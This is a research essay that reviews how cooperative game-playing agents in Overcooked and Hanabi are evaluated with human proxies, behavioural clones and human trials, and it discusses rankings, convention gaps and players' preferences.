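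To test any of the claims, researchers have to pair the same agents with both the proxy and people. Agreement on the best method alone is weak evidence, since a random ranking of six methods would put the right one first one time in six. Comparing the full rankings is more informative, because six methods form 15 pairs and a random ranking would order only about half of them correctly.

### The first paired trial

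Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 simulations that agents trained with a clone scored much higher with the human proxy than agents trained by self-play or in a small population. They then repeated the comparison with 60 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one of the three kinds of agent, in all five original Overcooked kitchens and always in the same order. Games lasted 400 steps, as in the simulations.

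The clone-trained agents did best in three kitchens and about as well as the next-best agents in the other two. Their overall lead had a p-value of .01 against the self-play agents and below .01 against the population agents. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good.) The trial therefore supports the proxy test's result that clone-trained agents were the best of the three.

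These results leave out 41 of a possible 300 games. Carroll and colleagues removed games that were cut short or in which the person did nothing. They also removed many in which participants seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the p-value for the lead over self-play rose to .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. The paper also reports a joint test of all three agents on this larger set, F(2, 250) = 4.10, and gives its p-value as below .01. The correct value is

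(1 + 2 × 4.10 / 250)^(−125) ≈ .018

so the difference is still significant at .05, but less securely than the paper states.

The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents carrying a soup always went right and then down to the serving counter, even when somebody was standing in the way. People could learn this and keep out of the way, but the proxy could not, because it has no memory. A fixed proxy will therefore tend to exaggerate how badly rigid agents do with people. This is evidence against the claim that proxy scores predict absolute scores with people, but not necessarily against the claim that they predict the ranking.

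The published proxy scores and human scores also come from slightly different agents. After the trial, Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings and updated the simulations, but did not repeat the games with people.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) later tested new Overcooked agents with a proxy of this type instead of people. They justified this by saying that Carroll and colleagues (2019) had found that proxy scores "correlated well" with human ones. The 2019 paper reports that the two sets of scores followed the same trend, but gives no correlation coefficient.

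Even a high correlation coefficient could mislead, because everyone scores higher in some kitchens than in others. Suppose that in an easy kitchen, agents A and B score 100 and 80 with the proxy, but 80 and 100 with people. In a hard kitchen, they score 40 and 20 with the proxy, but 20 and 40 with people. The correlation over the four pairs of scores is 0.8, although in both kitchens the agent that scores higher with the proxy scores lower with people.

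Laidlaw and Dragan found that agents that remembered a partner's earlier actions did about as well with the proxy as agents without memory. They suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. But the result might also have been different with people. The proxy has only one style of play in each kitchen, so the ability to adapt to different partners does little to raise an agent's score.

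### Two trials from 2026

Two papers from 2026 compared more methods, and each found that its own new method came first with both programs and people.

Zhang and colleagues call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play. They train several partners by self-play in many different computer-generated kitchens and save each partner at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then train a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens. The new agent must also predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

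This agent had the highest average score in cross-play, with clones and with people. The tests with programs covered all five original kitchens, but the human trial covered only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each of the 73 participants played six 200-step games in one of these kitchens, one with each method. Zhang and colleagues present the scores in charts and mainly discuss the winner, so the paper is much better evidence for which method came first than for how the others ranked.

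The largest failures in the simulations were not tested with people. Most of the rival methods train a separate agent for each kitchen, and these agents failed in 100 generated kitchens where they had not trained. People played with them only in two kitchens where they had trained. The new agent had not trained in either one, which makes its win with people more impressive.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied it to games with people, the participants it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, but it suggests that agents can learn something about human skill from simulated partners at different stages of training.

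Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied partners by penalising them for coming near certain situations. A partner that has to avoid one corner of the kitchen, for example, will learn another route to the pot. Its reward at each step is

r − α Σ 1 / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε)

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the new state of the game, and the sum runs over the blocked states s̃. The number α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The agent under test trains with these partners half of the time and with copies of itself the other half, always for the ordinary reward.

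A partner that avoided essential states, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, would be useless. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state would lower the expected score, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training. At first it is equally likely to block any state, but by the end, if blocking one state would lower the expected score by two points more than blocking another, the program is only about 14% as likely to choose it.

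In the human trial, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. They did not know which method they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, both with people and with clones. Kang and colleagues show those scores only in a chart, but give numbers for cross-play and for the average number of soups delivered with people. The table averages both over the five kitchens.

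| Method | Training partners | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | Partners with blocked states, and copies of itself | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| E3T | Copies of itself that sometimes act at random | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| MEP | A population rewarded for varied actions | 107.6 | 2.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | Self-play agents and their earlier versions | 223.8 | 1.4 |
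| GAMMA | Partners drawn from a generative model | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | Copies of itself | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| CEC | Copies of itself, in varied kitchens | 155.6 | – |

State blocking has the highest cross-play score and the most deliveries with people, but the other methods rank very differently on the two measures. E3T and MEP have the two lowest cross-play scores but the second and third most deliveries with people. Five methods besides state blocking have both figures, which gives ten pairs to compare. Two pairs are in the same order on both measures, seven are in opposite orders, and one is tied on deliveries.

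Part of the mismatch comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents averaged 499 in cross-play and MEP agents 64. If that kitchen is left out, cross-play scores predict four pairs correctly and five incorrectly, which is still no better than guessing. The delivery counts still include it because there are no separate figures for each kitchen. Deliveries are also an imperfect measure of the team's score. Kang and colleagues do not say whether they counted soups served by both cooks or only by the agent. If they counted only the agent's, a method that left the serving to people would look worse than it was.

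The table also shows that cross-play can exaggerate an improvement. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking method borrows two other components from E3T. When they removed the partners with blocked states, its average cross-play score in every kitchen was the same as E3T's. Adding these partners therefore more than doubled the cross-play score, from 126.4 to 278.6. When paired with people, the method delivered only about 12% more soups than E3T.

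First place in cross-play is also partly a result of tuning. Kang and colleagues chose α and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured self-play and cross-play, so the human trial is the more independent test of the method. Studies may also be more likely to be published when results with programs and people agree, since a new method that won with programs but lost with people would make a less attractive paper. Two more cases of a new method winning with both kinds of partner are therefore weaker evidence for proxies than they seem.

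### Differences that clones miss

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues introduced HSP, which trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences. They tested it and three other methods with Carroll and colleagues' clones in three kitchens. They also divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens, including those three. The volunteers first played freely to get to know the agents, then tried to score as many points as possible.

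In Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP scored about the same with the clones. MEP averaged 108.8 points in one seat and 111.1 in the other, and HSP averaged 107.4 and 106.6. With people, however, HSP scored significantly higher than every other method. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led by about 9 and 13 points with the clones, but all the methods did about equally well with people. In Wang and colleagues' later ranking for Counter Circuit, HSP also placed above MEP with people but below it with clones.

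The likely cause in Counter Circuit is that HSP agents passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents did when playing with people. The clones for this kitchen are weak players, so they may give an agent few chances to show that it can pass. The difference did appear with a hand-written bot that kept putting onions on counters. HSP averaged 107.5 with this bot, and the next best method averaged 88.9.

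Yu and colleagues also compared how clones and people divide the work. For each recorded game, they calculated the player's share of the onions the team put into pots and of the soups it delivered. A player who adds 24 of 30 onions and delivers 2 of 10 soups would have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. When they plotted these shares for three kitchens, the clones' games covered only part of the area the human games covered. They concluded that tests with clones cannot give a comprehensive comparison of methods.

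This is good evidence that a clone does not represent the whole range of human players, but weaker evidence that it is unlike any particular person, because one person's games would also cover only part of the area. Missing styles of play change a ranking only if some methods do much better with them than others. Suppose that 70% of people play in the clone's style. Agent A scores 100 with them and 40 with everyone else, while agent B scores 95 and 90. A beats B by 5 points with the clone, but with people in general A averages 82 and B 93.5.

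Something similar happened in Distant Tomato, a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. HSP averaged 277.9 points with a hand-written bot that only put tomatoes in the pot, and no other method averaged more than 23.3. With people who preferred onions, HSP averaged 340.3 and fictitious co-play 343.7. The other agents also spoiled people's tomato soups by adding onions, so the weakness the bot exposed was real. But the bot could not show how much that weakness would lower average scores with people, because that depends on how many of them want to make tomato soup.

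Liang and colleagues relied on games with people to judge agents that had trained with clones, and their results support that choice. In a check with a held-out clone, their agent GAMMA-HA, which trains with a generative model adjusted to human data, did not do much better than an agent trained with an ordinary clone. But with people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA averaged 91.1 points and the clone-trained agent averaged 53.5. With people in Multi-strategy Counter, a more complex kitchen, the averages were 93.1 and 85.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43).

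Scores with the clone were a better guide to scores with people when the agents had been trained without human data. Liang and colleagues took the training partners from three existing methods, fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi, and used a generative model to create more partners like them. In tests with the clone, this raised or matched each method's score in all six kitchens. In tests with people, it raised all three methods' scores in both kitchens tested, and five of these six improvements were statistically significant. This supports using the clone to compare two versions of the same method, which is easier than ranking unrelated methods.

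### How well one human trial predicts another

We shouldn't expect a proxy to predict the results of a human trial better than another human trial would. Liang and colleagues provide a rough measure of this limit because their paper also includes an earlier set of human results, which they label outdated. Six methods appear in both sets.

| Method | Counter Circuit, earlier | Counter Circuit, final | Multi-strategy Counter, earlier | Multi-strategy Counter, final |
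|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 32.1 | 26.2 | 44.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious co-play with GAMMA | 77.8 | 57.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 69.6 | 56.9 | 32.0 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 77.8 | 72.2 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| Trained with a clone | 61.8 | 53.5 | 97.7 | 85.3 |
| Trained with a clone and GAMMA | 72.3 | 59.7 | 95.7 | 77.5 |

The order of the methods is almost the same in both sets, with two neighbouring methods changing places in each kitchen. The scores are much less stable. In Counter Circuit, all six fell by 6 to 20 points. Liang and colleagues do not explain what changed between the two sets, and they may have retrained some agents as well as recruiting different people. Still, the results suggest that it is realistic to expect a proxy to rank methods accurately, but perhaps not to predict their scores accurately.

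Scores with people also depend on how experienced the players are, so there is no single human score to predict. About half of the participants in the final trial called themselves novices at Overcooked, and people's scores improved over the session. The same agents would probably have scored higher with experienced players, or with the same people after more practice.

The ranking also depends on the kitchen. In the final trial, the agent trained with an ordinary clone ranked eighth of nine methods in Counter Circuit and third in Multi-strategy Counter. A proxy may therefore have to predict quite different rankings in different kitchens. Most paired trials cover two to five kitchens, all in the same game.

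### Trials with people in Hanabi

Human trials in Hanabi have usually compared only two agents at a time. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 trial, 20 members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on average. Cross-play scores had predicted this result, and scores with the 2021 clone bot would have too.

With only two agents, a coin toss would have picked the winner half the time. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences. If the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible when some games end in zero, the average gap over 20 people has a standard error of about 2.2. The trial could then reliably detect only a true difference of about 6 points or more. The result therefore fits the claim that programs can reveal a large failure, but it is weak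 evidence of how well they rank agents of similar strength.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger agent with people. They first improved a clone by letting it search for better moves while staying close to human play. They then trained a best response to the improved clone, again with a penalty for moving too far from human behaviour. Finally, the agent used the same kind of search during games to help it in situations it had not met in training.

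People played with the new agent in two trials. In the first, people of varied skill played with partners they did not know and scored higher with the new agent than with human experts. In the second, experts played repeatedly with the new agent and with an ordinary best response to a clone, and the new agent did better.

Scores with the clone used to train the ordinary best response could not have predicted the second result. If the training succeeded, that best response would score highest with that clone, whatever people thought of it. Scores with a different clone might have predicted the result correctly, but only a test with people could confirm that.

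### One agent and two Hanabi proxies

Off-belief learning at level 4 averaged 16.76 points with the clone bot of 2021 and 21.04 with the AH2AC2 proxies of 2025. Both tests used two-player Hanabi with strict scoring, and both kinds of partner learned from human games. The averages are more than four points apart, so as forecasts of the agent's average with people, at least one must be off by more than two points.

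The gap could have several causes:

- The clone bot learned from more than twice as many games as the proxies, and from a different website. The proxies' collection also leaves out the worst results.
- Players on Board Game Arena, the source of the clone bot's games, probably share fewer conventions than the H-Group players on hanab.live. The agent's way of reading hints may suit one group better than the other.
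- The proxies are stronger players, thanks to their extra practice in self-play. They averaged 22.76 with each other, while the clone bot averaged 21.01 with a copy of itself.

The partners' skill probably does not explain the whole difference. The agent scores about 80% as much with the clone bot as the bot scores with a copy of itself, and about 92% as much with the proxies as they score together. But adjusting for skill this way is crude, because a partner can play well with its copy and still lose all its lives with an unfamiliar player.

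The two tests agree more closely on ranking than on scores. In both, off-belief learning came first, other-play second and self-play third, with scores of 16.76, 8.55 and 0.83 in 2021 and 21.04, 13.91 and 10.16 in 2025. The comparison is loose because the self-play agents were trained with different algorithms, and it covers only three methods. It still fits the pattern in Overcooked, where large differences between methods carry over from one kind of partner to another more reliably than scores do.

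Researchers could separate some of the causes with four proxies. They would train one clone on each website's games, using the same network and the same number of games, and then make a second version of each clone with self-play and a penalty. If off-belief learning's score changed mainly between websites, the cause would be the games or the conventions. If it changed mainly between the first and second versions of the clones, the cause would be the extra training. Researchers could also select games with similar scores from the two websites to separate conventions from skill. Players from each website would still need to play with the same agent, because comparing the proxies only with one another cannot show which is closest to people.

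## Which human conventions a clone keeps and loses

A clone bot can predict most human moves and still misread a hint that people use only occasionally. Such misreadings hardly change average scores or prediction rates, so detecting them requires measuring each kind of play separately. Fukushima and colleagues proposed a way to do this, the convention gap, in September 2026. A month later, Fukushima and Puphal used it to test what clones of human players learn.

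### Predicted failures minus observed failures

The convention gap compares how often played cards fail with how often they should fail on grounded information alone. For N played cards,

Gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that card i fails, given the hints and the visible cards, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it did not. A positive gap means that players failed less often than grounded information predicts.

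In Hanabi, a program can calculate pᵢ exactly. It considers every hand the player could hold, weights each one by the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it, and finds the share of the total weight that belongs to hands in which the played card fails. In the earlier example of a card known to be red or blue, eight unseen cards fit the hints, and only three of them, the red 2 and two copies of the blue 4, are playable. The chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player made eight such plays and only one failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 12.5 = +50 percentage points.

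The calculation covers the whole hand because a hint about one card can rule out possibilities for another. For example, if hints show that a neighbouring card is the last unseen red 1, the played card cannot be a red 1.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond the literal content of each action.
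3. The player whose cards count towards the gap acts only on the record of the game, with no outside information.

Under these conditions, every arrangement of hidden cards that fits the record is equally likely, so the calculated chances of failure are correct. The second condition is hard to meet. Even a partner that chooses at random among all legal hints breaks it slightly, because a hint must point out at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. A partner meets the condition by choosing one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or rank. In simulations with partners that met it, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

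A gap that stays above or below zero over many games shows that at least one condition fails, but it does not prove that the players share a convention. They might have chatted during the game, or the partner might prefer to hint at playable cards. The human games illustrate the second possibility. If people had always played the card in their hand with the lowest calculated risk at the moments when they chose to play, those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, against a prediction of 27.1%. The gap would have been +11.5 points even though the choice of card, though not the decision of when to play, was based on grounded information alone.

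The cards that people actually played had a higher calculated risk of failing, 31.4%, but only 5.3% of them failed. This is better evidence that people were interpreting their partners' actions.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better play, either. An agent that plays only cards certain to succeed has a gap of zero and never loses a life. In an earlier study with people, one of the three AI partners, called Full, had a gap of +16.9 on its own plays, and 15.4% of those plays failed. The other two waited until they were almost certain, so their gaps were zero and their plays almost never failed.

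### Gaps for people and programs

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to two-player games from several sources. The off-belief agents played with copies of themselves. Those at higher levels inferred more from a partner's past actions.

| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
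| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based bots | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The off-belief results are as expected from the training method. Higher levels play cards that look riskier on grounded information, but these cards fail less often than the level-1 agent's. Human pairs have a larger gap between apparent risk and actual failures than any level, although they are not stronger players. They averaged 18.52 points per game, while level 5 averaged 24.16.

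The figure for people with AI partners combines very different results for three partners. People took similar risks with each, playing cards with a predicted failure rate of 38% to 41%. With Full and Intentional, which choose each hint to prompt a particular action, 14.4% and 17.6% of these cards failed. With Outer, which does not reason about intent, 34.4% failed. The predicted rate therefore exceeded the actual rate by 24.1 percentage points with Full, 20.2 with Intentional and 6.2 with Outer. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference isn't just due to better players having better partners.

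The gap therefore depends on both players, as off-belief agents also show. When a level-5 agent plays a card that its partner has just pointed out by colour, the play fails 0.8% of the time if the partner is a copy of itself and 13.3% of the time if the partner is a level-1 agent. The level-5 agent follows the same policy in both cases, but the level-1 agent doesn't reserve colour hints for playable cards.

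The gap also doesn't measure how many points a convention is worth. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the situation that contributes most to the gap. The agents' average score fell by about two points, from 24.10 to 22.07. They remembered the hint and made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When the researchers banned playing any card known only by its colour, the agents lost 5.77 points.

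### Hints about one card that mean another

People and level-5 agents respond almost equally well to ordinary colour hints. When they play a card that their partner has just pointed out by colour, the gap is +40.9 for people and +40.3 for level 5. They differ most in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a hint about one card means the partner should play a different one.

The best-known example is the finesse, in which a player plays an unseen card to make sense of a hint to someone else. *The Finesse*, a page in the H-Group community's guide, explains how the player knows which card to play. The hint implies that someone holds the missing card. The player first looks for a match among the cards that hints have already pointed out. If there is none, the missing card should be the leftmost card in their hand that no hint has pointed out.

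In human games, 2.64% of plays came immediately after a colour hint about another card, and these plays had a gap of +61.3. Level 5 made such plays about a tenth as often, with a gap of +13.7. After a rank hint about another card, the gap was +41.1 for people and +10.3 for level 5. The clearest evidence comes from 193 human plays of a card that no hint had touched, made immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on grounded information, 69.6% of these plays were expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

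Fukushima and Puphal say that the pattern matches the finesse. But the guide's example has three players, and all the games they analysed had two. A two-player team can follow the same principle if both cards are in one hand, but other published systems would produce the pattern more directly. *Intro to Referential Sieve* describes a system, invented in 2021, in which a colour hint normally means that the partner should play the card immediately to the left of the one it points out. Its opening example is a two-player game on hanab.live. *Turbo v2*, a system written specifically for two players, uses colour hints in the same way.

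Sorting the human plays by position could help separate these explanations, because a finesse calls for the leftmost untouched card, while the other systems usually call for the neighbour of the hinted card. These are sometimes the same card. Other systems probably do not explain the whole pattern, because it also appears in the public AH2AC2 games, with a gap of +48.9 after colour hints, and Dizdarević and colleagues say those games follow the H-Group conventions.

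The reason off-belief agents rarely use indirect reference is less clear. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it, so a new meaning has to develop from habits the lower level already has. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a series of agents built this way may be unable to hint about one card through another. This is plausible, but they have not tested it by changing the training method.

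### Cloning people and cloning level 5

To find out which of these conventions a clone keeps, Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on human games and another on games between level-5 agents. The human clone learned from 1,700 of the public two-player AH2AC2 games, with 158 held back. The level-5 clone was a control with the same network, training settings and amount of data. If it learned the level-5 agents' conventions, the training method could not explain why the human clone missed any of the human ones.

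Before training, the researchers registered four predictions:

- The level-5 clone would keep its source's pattern of gaps, including the response to colour hints.
- The human clone would keep the response to colour hints but lose indirect reference and plays of cards that no hint had touched.
- Clones trained on more games would preserve more.
- The human clone would play less coherently with a copy of itself than the level-5 clone would.

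The last prediction came true, which nearly ruined the experiment. When paired with copies of themselves, the human clone scored zero in every game and the level-5 clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the original level-5 agent for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays.

| Situation | People | Level 5 | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just hinted by colour | +51 to +52 | +56.8 | +59.9 |
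| Any card, after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, after a rank hint about another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

The figures for people come from games between people, and those for level 5 come from games between level 5 agents. The last four rows overlap because many cards that no hint had touched were played after a hint about another card. The clone's figures for indirect reference are imprecise. The 95% interval around its gap of −5.7 runs from −21.6 to +12.9, so the true gap could be slightly positive, though still far below the human one.

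The control clone did much better. Its gaps across situations correlated at 0.929 with those of level 5. More data also helped: in a series of level-5 clones, the correlation rose from 0.842 with 1,858 games to 0.916 with 5,000 and 0.967 with 20,000. The 20,000-game clone's overall gap was +21.2, almost the same as its source's +21.7.

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that a clone loses conventions that are rare in its training data, however large their gaps are. This is plausible. From the published shares, I estimate that the 1,700 training games contain around 12,500 plays of a card just hinted by colour, but only about 430 plays that follow a colour hint about another card. The second convention also requires the clone to learn much more, because it must work out which of several cards the hint refers to.

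### The partner problem

The fixed partner makes it hard to tell whether the clone lost indirect reference, because level 5 almost never uses a hint about one card to mean another. A clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would respond to some of level 5's colour hints by playing a different card that no hint had touched, and the play would usually fail because the hint did not refer to that card. The clone's gap would be low or negative even though it had kept the convention.

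Human players may also have negative gaps with partners that don't share their conventions. When human pairs played cards that no hint had touched, 22.3% failed, against a predicted 68.5%. When people played such cards with AI partners, 84.3% failed, against a predicted 72.2%. The two groups were different people on different platforms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The control doesn't remove this problem, because the level-5 clone played with the agent it had learned to imitate, while the human clone played with a partner that used other conventions. On newly drawn cards that no hint had touched, the level-5 clone had a gap of +2.6, compared with −32.0 for the human clone, although both had the same partner. Fukushima and Puphal conclude from this that the partner alone cannot explain the human clone's result. But only the level-5 clone had learned when level 5's behaviour makes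 playing such a card safe.

The partner also makes the human clone in the first row of the table look better than it is. Level 5's colour hints nearly always mark playable cards, so the clone only has to play the cards that are hinted. This may be why its gap of +59.9 is higher than that of the people it imitates.

A simpler test would need no partner. The 158 held-back games should contain about 40 plays that follow a colour hint about another card. Researchers could show the clone the position before each play and record the probability it gives to the card the person played. Low probabilities would show that the clone had not learned the convention. AH2AC2's hidden test games should contain about 200 more examples, enough for a fairly precise answer.

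### What this means for the AH2AC2 proxies

The experiment did not include the AH2AC2 proxies, which were trained on far more games than these clones and then improved through self-play. If the share of indirect plays is the same throughout the collection, the two-player proxies were trained on about 25,000 plays that followed a colour hint about another card, nearly 60 times as many as the small clone. The results for level-5 clones suggest that this much data could preserve much more of the human conventions.

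The published checks on the proxies cannot settle the question. In the public two-player games, just under 2% of plays, or about 0.7% of all moves, follow a hint about another card, so a proxy that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy at predicting human moves. The two broad averages of behaviour might not reveal the problem either. The organisers have everything they need for a more direct check, which would be to calculate the convention gap for games between proxies, one situation at a time.

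A missing convention could also distort the leaderboard. If the proxy never used indirect reference, an agent that understood it would gain nothing from that knowledge and might lose lives by giving hints that the proxy misread. An agent that took every hint at face value would be safer with the proxy than with an experienced hanab.live player.

### Whom the hanab.live games represent

The human pairs and the AH2AC2 proxies' training data both come from hanab.live, where many players have studied the game. According to H-Group's *About*, the group started in February 2016, and its members agree on conventions at the start of each game. Their list of conventions grew so long that they began to document it officially.

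H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* gives an idea of how much there is to learn. For example, a player with several 1s should normally play them in a set order, and skipping one signals that the next player should keep their oldest unhinted card. Other conventions specify when a hint means that a player should play the second, third or fourth of their unhinted cards. Few people would work out these conventions from the rules of Hanabi during a game.

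Chen (2023) writes in *the depth of hanabi* that before Chen's group learned the H-Group conventions in 2020, their games were mostly guesswork and they rarely got a perfect score, even on hanab.live. The conventions removed most of the guesswork. The website also records what each hint has revealed and lets players look back through the game, so they don't have to remember hints as people at a table do.

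The convention gap is consistent with players learning from a common source. The gap was +22.1 for pairs that shared only one game in the sample and whose members played at most two, compared with +26.6 for pairs that shared at least five. But the sample covers only nine days in February 2026, so some pairs in the first group may have played together many times before.

Many games on the site also involve bots. Known bots played cards in 457 of the 1,055 completed games in Fukushima and colleagues' sample before they filtered it. Bots on the site use conventions like the H-Group's, so they are hard to detect from their play alone. If the AH2AC2 collection includes many such games, its proxies partly imitate bots.

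Experienced players elsewhere may follow different rules. In *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a Board Game Arena forum discussion, a player warns beginners that the site mostly uses a different system from the H-Group's. The two overlap a good deal, but the player says that one H-Group rule about colour hints does not apply there. Under that rule, a hint that points out several cards, including the receiver's oldest unhinted one, is mainly about that oldest card. One forum post is weak evidence about a whole website, but if it is right, the same colour hint could direct an H-Group player and a Board Game Arena player, or clones of them, to different cards.

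## What a team score leaves out

Even a test with a proxy that reproduced every human convention would measure only how many points the team earned. The score would not show whether people like playing with the agent, whether the pair would improve with practice, or how the agent handles rare situations.

### When scores and preferences disagree

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 adults to play two-player Hanabi with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and with an agent trained by other-play. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because other-play is meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

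After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. After every game, they rated statements about the agent, such as whether they understood its intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner, and comments suggest that people who reported a low workload with the other-play agent had often given up. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

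Participants did not always prefer the agent they scored higher with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. A trial with only beginners might have missed the problem.

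One agent may still have been better than the other. From the score gaps published for the ten participants with the largest differences, I estimate that the average gap had a standard error of just over one point per game, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of two points. The main result would still hold, because a small advantage in score would not explain such a strong preference.

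*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 14-item questionnaire about how cooperative a partner seems. In the study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, the rule-based bot Piers, and an agent that had learned by playing with Piers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the person 4.1 on average, Piers 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The researchers told them whether each partner was human before they answered. This may explain part of the small gap between the person and Piers, but it is less likely to explain the large gap between the two programs.

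Scores and preferences can also agree. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play with three agents, and 48 of them preferred the agent with the highest average score (476.0, against 370.4 for the next best). Agreement is more likely when one agent scores far higher than the others.

### Predicting preference without people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looks for measures, taken from games between programs, that predict people's preferences among AI teammates. Such a measure could serve as a reward in training, where asking people about every game would be impractical.

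The researchers first had many Hanabi agents play with one another, 125 games per pairing. They then chose eight agents for a trial with 241 people. Participants each played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. They rated both agents on six statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating.

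One of the measures was action diversity, the entropy of an agent's choices:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of turns on which the agent takes action a, out of 20 possible actions. An agent that always takes the same action has a diversity of 0, and one that takes all 20 equally often has ln 20, or about 3.0. Action-response diversity applies the same formula to pairs consisting of one player's action and the other's reply. Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's action reveals about what the partner will do next.

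The table gives each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, so the researchers also calculated the correlations without it.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with other algorithms | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Action diversity | −0.09 | 0.30 |
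| Action-response diversity | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that a team's score predicts preference less well than several other measures do. In this table, only action-response diversity and instantaneous coordination are better predictors than the score with people in both columns. The result for instantaneous coordination is hard to compare with the rest because the researchers fitted a curve to it and straight lines to the other measures, and a curve can fit data more closely.

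They argue that a general-purpose reward for training good teammates is unlikely to exist. Hanabi allows so little communication that preferences should be easier to predict there than in most tasks, yet no measure correlated more than moderately with them. They recommend combining several measures instead.

The results for action diversity support their caution. The random bot had the most diverse actions of all eight agents and the lowest teamwork rating, so an agent rewarded for diversity alone would learn to play like it. Diversity predicted higher ratings only among agents that played sensibly.

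But the weak correlations do not show that preference is unpredictable. Each measure taken from games between programs has one value per agent, so it cannot account for the different ratings that people gave the same agent. If differences between the agents' average ratings accounted for 16% of the variation in individual ratings, for example, even a perfect predictor of those averages would have a correlation of 0.4 with individual ratings (the square root of 0.16). A correlation of 0.33 might therefore be close to the best that any such measure could achieve.

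A measure could also look better than it is, because the ratings concern only eight agents and it could match the order of their averages by chance. The p-values understate this risk because they treat about 480 ratings as independent. I think the study gives good reason not to train agents on any one of these measures, but it provides little evidence about a reward learned directly from many people's ratings.

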